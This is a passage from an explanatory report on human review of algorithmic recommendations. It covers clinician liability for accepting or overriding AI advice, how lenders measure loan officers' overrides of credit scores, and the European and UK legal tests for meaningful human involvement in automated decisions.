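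The comparison can't show how the radiologists reached their conclusions, because a radiologist who examined the AI's result and rejected it would have left the same report as one who never opened it. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues think many of the radiologists did not rely on the AI.

### How negligence law judges the clinician

A treating doctor's duty of care is rarely in doubt, so most malpractice cases depend on whether the doctor breached it and whether the breach caused the harm. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English test for breach. A doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The rule comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case in which a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy without muscle relaxants or restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether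 these were necessary, and the patient lost. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords clarified that the medical opinion must also have a logical basis.

American juries and German judges hold doctors to similar standards. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, both countries have moved from treating customary practice as the standard towards asking what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

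Suppose a doctor overrides a drug interaction alert and the patient is injured. The doctor might point out that colleagues override nine in ten such alerts. Under *Bolam*, that should help if the colleagues had a medical reason, such as knowing that the interaction is harmless at low doses. A shared habit of clicking past warnings isn't a medical opinion, and it would be hard to defend as logical under *Bolitho*.

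Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, and most legal analysis relies on older cases like these. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England. These are claims, not judgments, so they don't yet show how an English court would treat a doctor who accepted or overrode AI advice.

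### Accepting and overriding

Berz gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool to look for brain tumours. The tool finds nothing, the doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone discovers the tumour the harm is irreversible. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if it had a recommendation from an official body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England.

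That defence is weaker if the doctor used the tool for something it wasn't designed for, or on a type of patient it hadn't been tested on. It is weaker still if the patient's symptoms or other test results pointed to a tumour. Berz adds that when a mistake could be grave and the tool gives no understandable basis for its result, the doctor may need to confirm the result by conventional means. The automation bias experiments help explain why a doctor might overlook signs of a tumour, but the legal test is still what a reasonable doctor would have done.

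Berz finds no general duty for doctors to follow AI recommendations, even from a system more accurate than the average doctor. In Berz's view, a doctor should have to justify an override only if regulators had approved the tool, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A good justification might be that the patient differed from those the tool was designed for, or that there was evidence of bias in its training data, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

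The third condition seems too generous to doctors in some cases. A radiologist may not know why a well-tested system has marked a spot on a scan, but looking at the spot again takes a few seconds, so the lack of an explanation seems a poor excuse for not looking. The condition makes more sense for advice to change a treatment, because following an unexplained recommendation may expose the patient to a new danger.

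Berz also argues that a patient would need to show that the AI was better than this doctor in this case. That is hard to reconcile with the English standard of care, which Berz describes as objective and which isn't lower for a less skilled doctor. A weak radiologist can't defend an override by arguing that no one could have expected better judgment from them.

The facts of the individual case matter more for causation. The patient must prove that the harm probably would not have happened without the breach. If a radiologist carelessly dismissed a correct flag, but the cancer was already untreatable, the radiologist did not cause the death. If a doctor carelessly accepted a wrong recommendation, the patient must show that a proper check would have found the error in time to make a difference. The AI's general accuracy can't settle either question. Berz notes that English courts have been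 reluctant to treat population statistics as proof of what happened to one person.

### The hospital and the developer

In the United States, liability falls mainly on the doctor. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that hospitals may share it, but no federal law divides responsibility between doctors and AI systems in all cases. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies usually face little liability, and that developers of AI tools will probably be better able to protect themselves.

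A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, but it can also be at fault itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one alert that appeared by mistake whenever outpatient staff opened a patient's record. Another relied on diagnoses in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. If a hospital knows about errors like these and doesn't fix them, it trains its staff to ignore alerts, and it should share the blame when someone ignores a correct one.

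Developers have information that neither the doctor nor the hospital can easily obtain. A draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asks developers to warn customers before installing new versions, and encourages them to report how well a system works for different groups of patients. If a new version became worse at finding fractures in children and the developer told nobody, a radiologist who trusted it would have a strong defence. But proving the developer's fault could be difficult. Berz points out that AI systems make mistakes even when nobody has been negligent, so a wrong result doesn't by itself prove that the developer was at fault.

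The draft says that practices and the doctors who use AI ultimately bear liability for the care they give. This is a professional body's view and doesn't bind courts, and the draft warns against using it to set a legal standard. Radiologists disagree about what the rule should be. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

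### Keeping a flag that the radiologist dismissed

Hospitals differ in what AI output they keep. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some store AI findings permanently with the images, and Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues could do their study only because their hospital had kept the output. The American College of Radiology's draft recommends against storing output permanently unless the radiologist has made it part of the normal reporting process. It also recommends that practices log every acceptance, rejection and override. A practice that followed both recommendations could have a record that a radiologist rejected an AI output but no copy of the output itself.

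A patient who sues in England or the United States can generally demand relevant electronic records that the hospital still has, including AI output and audit trails. If the hospital has deleted them, the outcome may depend on whether it had a duty to keep them. Berz compares two English cases. In *Keefe*, the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to take noise measurements that the law required. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a call log was missing, but nobody had been obliged to keep it, and the judge refused to hold its absence against the defendant.

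The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months is a short time for medical purposes, since a patient may not find out about a missed tumour until much later.

Long before the current AI systems, radiologists argued about whether to store the flags that computer-aided detection (CAD) software placed on mammograms. Watts, writing for an imaging trade site, opposed keeping every mark because, if a cancer later appeared where the software had marked healthy tissue, the old mark would create "a non-error that looks like malpractice".

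In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI system disagreed with radiologists' reports on 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays, but an outside radiologist found only 47 clinically relevant misses among them. The outside radiologist spent about three seconds on each case and may have overlooked a few. Even so, more than 99% of the disagreements, if stored, would have shown no important mistake by the radiologist, though a patient's lawyer could have presented any of them as an ignored warning.

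James Flynn, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, warns that keeping too much AI material creates litigation risks and can obscure the clinical notes.

The same X-rays are also a reason to keep flags, because the 47 misses might have gone unnoticed without flags. Patients also want to know about disagreements. In a survey described in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of 222 patients said that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should explain why.

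Stored output can also protect the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* notes that different versions of detection software may give different results on the same mammogram. Some practices keep only the processed image, but the software needs the raw one. A hospital that deletes the output may therefore be unable to recreate it. AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* suggests that a lawyer could run an old scan through newer, better software and show the court a mark that the radiologist never saw. The original output would be the best rebuttal because it would show what the software marked at the time.

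The arguments against storage are about how other people might misread a flag. Alaap Shah, Flynn's colleague, suggests limiting the patient's record to material a clinician has reviewed, applying a retention policy to drafts and advice, and keeping system logs and confidence scores separately. This would keep the notes readable, though a court could still order the hospital to hand over the rest. A short note written at the time, explaining why the radiologist dismissed the flag, would protect them better.

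## Overrides in lending decisions

Researchers usually judge a hospital's overrides by reading patients' charts one at a time. Bank supervisors have been more interested in how many overrides a bank makes and how the loans turn out. Lenders have also used recommendations for longer than hospitals have. The first credit scoring models were already more than 50 years old in 1997, according to *Credit Scoring Models*, a bulletin published that year by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

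### The score, the cutoff and the loan officer

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a cutoff, and the system recommends approving applicants at or above it and declining those below. A loan officer who approves someone below the cutoff makes a low-side override, and one who declines someone at or above it makes a high-side override.

Suppose the cutoff is 620. One applicant scores 605 because they have hardly ever borrowed, but they have paid their rent on time for ten years, which the score doesn't include. An officer who approves the loan makes a low-side override. Another applicant scores 700 but lost their job last week. Declining them is a high-side override.

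The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 manual chapter for its examiners, explains that managers set the cutoff by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. An officer who declines an applicant because a score of 619 is below the cutoff is therefore applying the managers' decision about how much risk to accept. An applicant who thinks the cutoff is in the wrong place has more of a complaint against the bank than against the officer.

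Some lenders let an officer decide when a score falls within a band around the cutoff. Others use two scores, and an applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a grey area. If the system makes no recommendation in these cases, the officer's decision isn't an override. A bank could therefore lower its override rate by widening the band, even if its officers decided just as many cases by judgment. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), the researcher Dan Immergluck describes another way the override rate can miss discretion. A mortgage lender can let outside brokers make the exceptions and have few or no overrides of its own.

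### What supervisors have expected

In a 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks to review reports on how overridden loans performed, and listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. The FDIC told its examiners to look at the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports, and assess whether overrides had made the bank's loans riskier. It reasoned that "a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score", but accepted that the rate might rise temporarily after a bank changed systems.

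To report overrides by type, a bank needs officers to choose a reason code for each one, such as "rental history" or "income not verified". Authority limits define who may override and by how much. For example, a junior officer might be allowed to approve loans under $10,000 for applicants who score up to 15 points below the cutoff, while a manager decides anything beyond that. The bank also needs to track overridden loans separately, because a few hundred bad ones would hardly change the average for a portfolio of 50,000.

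These controls also help an investigator reviewing a single loan. An officer who exceeded their authority bears more responsibility, unless managers routinely tolerated it. A reason code is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, as the many irrelevant reasons in the hospital logs showed, so the investigator should check that the file for a "rental history" override contains rent records.

### Which guidance applies in late 2026

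Regulators have withdrawn much of the older guidance. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve issued new guidance on model risk, meaning the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a model's output. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew both the 1997 bulletin and the main model-risk guidance from 2011. The OCC's list of withdrawn documents covers only its own, so it doesn't include the FDIC's manual.

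The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is much less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers traditional statistical models and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It mentions "overlays" (adjustments to a model's output, such as lowering every score in a town where the main factory has closed) but not loan officers' overrides.

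A bank that stopped tracking overrides would therefore not be breaching this guidance, but it could not show that its officers' discretion was doing any good. The earlier documents are still useful evidence of what bankers have long considered careful practice. For an older loan, an investigator should apply the guidance in force on the day of the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also narrowed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending. For decades, the regulation covered disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. The CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026.

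Suppose a bank allows low-side overrides only for existing customers, most of whom are white. That policy could have been unlawful under the old regulation even if nobody intended to discriminate, but under the amended one it is unlawful only if the bank adopted or applied it in order to discriminate. An officer who makes exceptions for white applicants but not for similar Black applicants still breaks the law.

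However, that officer may be less likely to attract a federal examiner's attention. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the CFPB now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Few officers write down a discriminatory motive, and a pattern of uneven overrides is only circumstantial evidence of one. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the OCC has postponed its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

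Two lawsuits could overturn the changes. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and others sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. The amended regulation applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

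### Too many overrides or too few

Critics of human oversight usually worry that reviewers override too rarely, since an override rate near zero suggests rubber-stamping. Bank examiners have worried that lenders override too often, partly because exceptions can weaken a bank's control over risk and partly because discretion can hide discrimination.

Two applicants with identical data get the same score, whatever the scoring system's other faults. But a loan officer might approve one applicant with a score of 610 as "a good customer" and decline another with the same score and history. Each decision looks defensible by itself, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them. Immergluck cites Deposit Guaranty, a lender whose overrides favoured non-minority applicants.

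The two worries are compatible because they concern different failures. Oversight advocates want to know whether anyone assessed the case, while examiners want to know whether the bank treated similar cases alike. One office can fail on both counts. An officer who handles 1,000 applications might approve 20 friends below the cutoff and accept the other 980 recommendations unread. The override rate would be only 2%, despite favouritism in the overrides and rubber-stamping in the rest.

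A high override rate doesn't show whether the loan officers or the scoring system is at fault. The San Francisco Fed noted that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives. If officers keep approving applicants because of rent records that the score ignores, the bank should probably add rent payments to the score. Otherwise, an applicant's chances depend on whether their officer thinks to ask about rent.

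Some banks use a second review to check for missed overrides. In 2003, a committee at Fifth Third Bank held weekly reviews of every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant. Reviewing only some groups' refusals treats applicants differently by group, so a bank starting such reviews now would be safer reviewing every refusal near the cutoff.

### The loans nobody made

Lenders seem to have an advantage over hospitals in judging overrides because they eventually learn whether a loan is repaid, though only for the people they approve.

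| | Officer approves | Officer declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Score at or above the cutoff** | Accepts the recommendation. The bank sees whether the borrower repays. | High-side override. The bank never finds out. |
| **Score below the cutoff** | Low-side override. The bank sees whether the borrower repays. | Accepts the recommendation. The bank never finds out. |

A bank can test its low-side overrides, which are loans approved despite a score below the cutoff, for instance by comparing them with loans just above it. If the overrides default no more often, the officers are probably choosing well. The bank has no such test for high-side overrides, because applicants who were declined despite a passing score have no loan to default on. Declining ten good applicants out of excessive caution adds no defaults to an officer's record, but approving a single bad one does, so an officer judged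 only on defaults has a reason to decline whenever in doubt.

Even the visible results can mislead. Suppose 100 people score just below the cutoff and 20 of them would default if they got a loan. An officer approves the ten with the best rent records, and one defaults. The bank sees a default rate of 10% among people below the cutoff and may conclude that the cutoff is too strict. But 19 of the other 90, or about 21%, would default if approved. The officer picked the ten using information that the score doesn't contain, so their default rate is a poor guide to the rest. The FDIC warned that overrides can seriously compromise a model's results and later attempts to validate it.

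Lenders have no repayment data for loans they refused, so developers of scoring models use "reject inference", which means making assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. The FDIC explained that lending to these applicants just to find out would cost too much. A bank can sometimes learn from credit records that someone it refused went on to repay another lender. This evidence is useful but imperfect, since the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive, and there is none for people whom every lender refused.

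A refused applicant can seldom prove that they would have repaid the loan, so it is more practical for an investigator to ask whether the officer had a genuine reason at the time and applied it to other applicants in the same position.

### Giving lenders more discretion

The best way to avoid this problem is to give some lenders more discretion at random and compare their overall results with those of the other lenders. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* with 428 trade creditors, which are companies that supply goods to business customers and let them pay later. All of them used an online platform where a neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation.

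Lenders in the control group could still depart from the recommended limits, so the slider only made doing so easier. Deviations from those limits grew 18% more in the group with the slider. Lenders with the slider mainly shifted credit between customers without increasing the total. Their increases were larger on average than their cuts, which suggests they used the slider partly to give more credit to customers they thought the model had underrated.

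Lenders with the slider had better portfolios, measured by customers' later payments and credit scores. The improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media, presumably because the model already captured most of the available information about them.

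Discretion led to worse credit risk where several lenders competed for the same customer. Those lenders also gained more sales, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately. An auditor looking only at late payments would count these overrides as mistakes, even if the lender made a sensible commercial choice. The experiment was short and studied trade credit, which differs from a bank loan. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

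### A few well-aimed overrides

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on individual loan applications. Evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

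In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. Evaluators improved decisions by correcting its mistakes in a fairly small number of cases, but made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. Their corrections mainly reduced wrongful refusals of qualified applicants, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

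Evaluators were best at choosing when to disagree if the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. Showing the rationale hardly changed how often people disagreed, but it made their overrides more selective. This result is more encouraging than that of the CORA experiment, where doctors gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The two results are consistent if a rationale helps people catch errors when its flaws are visible but misleads them when it is wrong and plausible.

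The experiment is also a reason not to set officers a target for overrides. If most of the gain comes from a few cases, a bank that tells its staff to override 10% of recommendations to show they are paying attention will probably get many bad overrides.

### Officers' notes, hometowns and tiredness

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary work rather than an experiment, at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. The company fully automated its lending decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. Its AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

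The sample contains 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan where the system recommended 126,947, and charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%. The system had recommended declining about 61% of the loans. By the FDIC's reasoning, this company hardly had a cutoff. However, it had brought the officers back partly to reach customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data, so it wanted them to make many of these overrides.

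Average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the officers had kept the system's terms. The officers' changes still reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Chen and colleagues then examined when the changes added more or less profit. The table converts some of their results into yuan per 100,000 lent, and each figure compares loans that have a given feature with loans that don't.

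| Feature of the loan | Difference in what the officer added |
| --- | --- |
| The officer's notes describe family support for the borrower | +460 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 |
| The notes are unusually long | +370 |
| The officer approved it in the busiest hours | −230 |
| The officer approved it close to a public holiday | −380 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | −700 |
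| The officer and borrower share a hometown | −1,000 |

The useful notes contained information the system didn't have. One officer wrote that the borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers added less value when they asked for documents the system had already processed, perhaps because they trusted their own reading of the figures too much. A note that restates the credit data is therefore weaker evidence of a worthwhile assessment than one that adds a new fact.

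These are correlations, because nobody assigned the notes at random, and an officer may write more about applicants who are already promising. The profit on the system's terms is an estimate, because those loans were never made. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate on the system's terms, and that money not lent to people the system rejected would have gone to other customers at the average rate.

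The officers' apparent advantage came mostly from lending larger amounts. Very few borrowers in the sample ultimately failed to repay their principal, so larger loans nearly always meant more profit. The same policy could look much worse in a recession. Profit also doesn't measure how borrowers fared. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company could try to collect debts by contacting a borrower's relatives to shame them into paying.

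The study's data exclude refused applications, which the company says privacy law forbids it to keep. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, because officers rarely declined anyone the system had approved, so the missing cases are ones where the officer and the system agreed. That is reasonable for measuring what officers add to the system. But human reviewers are supposed to rescue creditworthy applicants whom the system rejects, and the study can't show how often they failed to.

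The company made some of the bad overrides more likely. It displayed officers' progress on a large screen in the meeting room so that they could see who was behind, and it had no formal policy of counting loan quality in their evaluations until July 2024, when it gave default rates the same weight as the number of approvals. After that change, hometown ties did less damage and notes about family support became more valuable, but tiredness and distrust of the system did more harm. If a loan from the first half of 2024 went wrong, the managers who chose the incentives should share the blame with the officer who approved it.

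*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending where algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Loan officers' advantage seems to come from information the model doesn't have, and they lose that advantage when they spend their time redoing the model's calculations.

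### Reasons for a refusal

In the European Union, the SCHUFA and KSV1870 decisions deal with credit scoring under data protection law. In the United States, Regulation B gives a refused applicant a more direct right to an explanation. The lender must notify a consumer within 30 days of receiving a completed application and, if it refuses, must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The Cooley summary lists three changes to the regulation in 2026, none of which concerns these notices.

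The lender must explain the refusal itself, so it can't send the applicant to the developer or excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand the model. In the notice, it has to give the principal reasons that actually led to the refusal, such as high debts or a short employment history. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The officer's reason and the model's may differ. The official commentary on Regulation B deals with this by asking which part of the process the applicant failed:

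- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the applicant passed the score and the officer then declined them, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even if the score used some of the same factors.
- If the score fell in a middle band and the officer declined the applicant after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both.

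After a high-side override, the lender therefore needs to give the applicant the officer's own reason. Suppose an applicant scores 700 and the officer declines them because the officer can't verify their income. The lender's software may still list the factors that lowered the score, such as "too many recent credit enquiries". If the lender sends that list, the applicant may spend months avoiding new credit instead of sending a payslip.

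When a lender uses a credit score in refusing an application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. According to the commentary, the lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, because a factor can lower an applicant's score without being why the lender turned them down.

The commentary's categories are harder to apply when an officer sees an AI recommendation on every file. A system might recommend declining an applicant because of high debts. If the officer reads the file and also finds the business plan unconvincing, the notice should probably give both reasons. If the officer clicks "decline" without opening the file and later chooses "business plan" from a menu, the debts were the real reason, and a notice that cites the business plan is wrong.

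An investigator can compare the notice with the model's output and the officer's notes from the day of the decision. A mismatch may result from a clerical error or a badly designed menu. But if the lender gives the applicant one reason and later gives a court another, the court may take the change as evidence that neither reason was the real one.

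## What the law accepts as human involvement

In Europe, a refused applicant's rights depend partly on whether a person really took part in the refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. A deployer can avoid those restrictions by giving a reviewer the final say, so regulators and courts have had to decide how much the reviewer must do.

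### Article 22 and the token review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

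The article doesn't define human involvement, but 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities require it to be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). So if a caseworker accepts every recommendation to stop someone's benefits without reading the files, the decisions still count as solely automated.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has since stopped the practice and has appealed the fine.

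Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A quick look would not have been enough under the 2017 guidelines, but nobody at Uber had reviewed the decisions, so the authority didn't have to decide how thorough a review must be.

### When the score is the decision

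A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumers whose scores are too low.

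The CJEU was worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank would have to but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The judgment therefore makes the agency responsible for producing the score. The agency needs a legal ground under Article 22 to do so, and must provide safeguards and meaningful information about the logic involved. Rijo reports a later case in which the CJEU held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. It has to submit that claim to the authority or court.

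A bank may still draw strongly on a credit score even if a loan officer signs each refusal. The CJEU considered how much the score affected the outcome and did not examine what the bank's staff did with each file. If officers read every low-scoring application carefully and still refuse 97% of them, they may be exercising real judgment, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that the bank draws strongly on the score. The court set no percentage, so the best evidence of the score's influence is probably the bank's record of approving people with low scores.

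The judgment doesn't make every developer responsible for its customers' decisions. SCHUFA held the personal data and calculated the scores itself, so the judgment probably doesn't apply to a developer that sells software for a bank to run on the bank's own data.

### Confirmed, then refused a minute later

In September 2025, after complaints from the privacy campaign group noyb, the Austrian data protection authority applied the same reasoning to KSV1870, a credit agency. A consumer had applied online for a contract with Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute.

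The speed was suspicious but didn't prove that nobody had reviewed the application. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved in the rejection. The supplier had used KSV1870's score as a decisive criterion.

The authority found KSV1870's automated decision unlawful because the company had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. It prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores from the consumer's data for use in automated decisions unless the consumer consents. The supplier's automated screening was lawful because the authority accepted that it was necessary for entering into a contract. But both companies had failed to give the consumer enough information.

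An investigator who looked only at the supplier would have found that its decision was lawful but poorly explained. The more serious breach occurred at a company that had no contract with the applicant.

### The UK test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. UK courts can consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

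- Article 22A sets out this test. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting how reliable they will be at work.
- Article 22B limits solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated. The organisation must tell people about the decision, and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
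- Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Most organisations in the UK may therefore automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards. But a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest to let a system refuse treatment on the basis of health records. If the hospital relied on public interest, the decision would also have to be necessary for a contract with the patient, or required or authorised by law.

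The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so the regulator's guidance matters. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft updated on 31 March, lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
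- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. The reviewer must act before the organisation applies the decision. If a bank's software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only when a customer complains, the original decision had no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

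The draft gives an example that passes the test, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can easily understand and check a list of arrival times, but would find it much harder to check a score meant to predict the employee's future commitment. This difference helps explain why the law singles out profiling.

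The ICO accepted comments on the draft until 29 May 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft shows how the regulator is likely to interpret the law, but it doesn't bind anyone. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). That code also seems unfinished, since Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) includes an article on what to expect from it.

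### Green candidates and red candidates

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment, applies the test to employers. Most of them told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates who scored near the bottom.

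In the chapter's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

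One recruitment process can therefore contain both kinds of decision. A manager may properly consider a green candidate while the system alone rejects a red candidate for the same job. An employer's notes on the people it interviewed would not show a regulator that a person was involved in rejecting the others.

The case study also shows that authority and access aren't enough. The manager could have opened a red candidate's answers and changed the result, but didn't try. An investigator needs to know which applications the manager opened to find out whether the manager tried.

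The strict reading is hard to apply in large-scale hiring, since an employer with 3,000 applicants for one job can't spend half an hour on each. The ICO says employers may either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or automate the decision and provide the safeguards.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and they apply even when a reviewer makes every decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A bank can't change that by adding a loan officer. The table shows the main duties on oversight and records for high-risk systems. "Providers" is the Act's term for developers.

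| Duty | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Developer |
| Build in automatic logging | Developer |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |
| Keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| Tell people that they are subject to AI-assisted decisions | Deployer |

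Article 14 requires a design that lets the overseer understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A developer whose screen hides the override button, or a deployer that assigns oversight to an untrained temporary worker, may therefore be in breach.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, which reproduces the Act's text, deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the logs are on the developer's servers, an investigator may have to ask the developer for them. Even detailed logs of the system's inputs and outputs may not show whether the reviewer read anything.

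For some biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. An explanatory recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya suggests that automatic log entries could be a sufficient record of the two checks. Such entries would record two confirmations even if both people had clicked within a second of seeing the match.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems now start later. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

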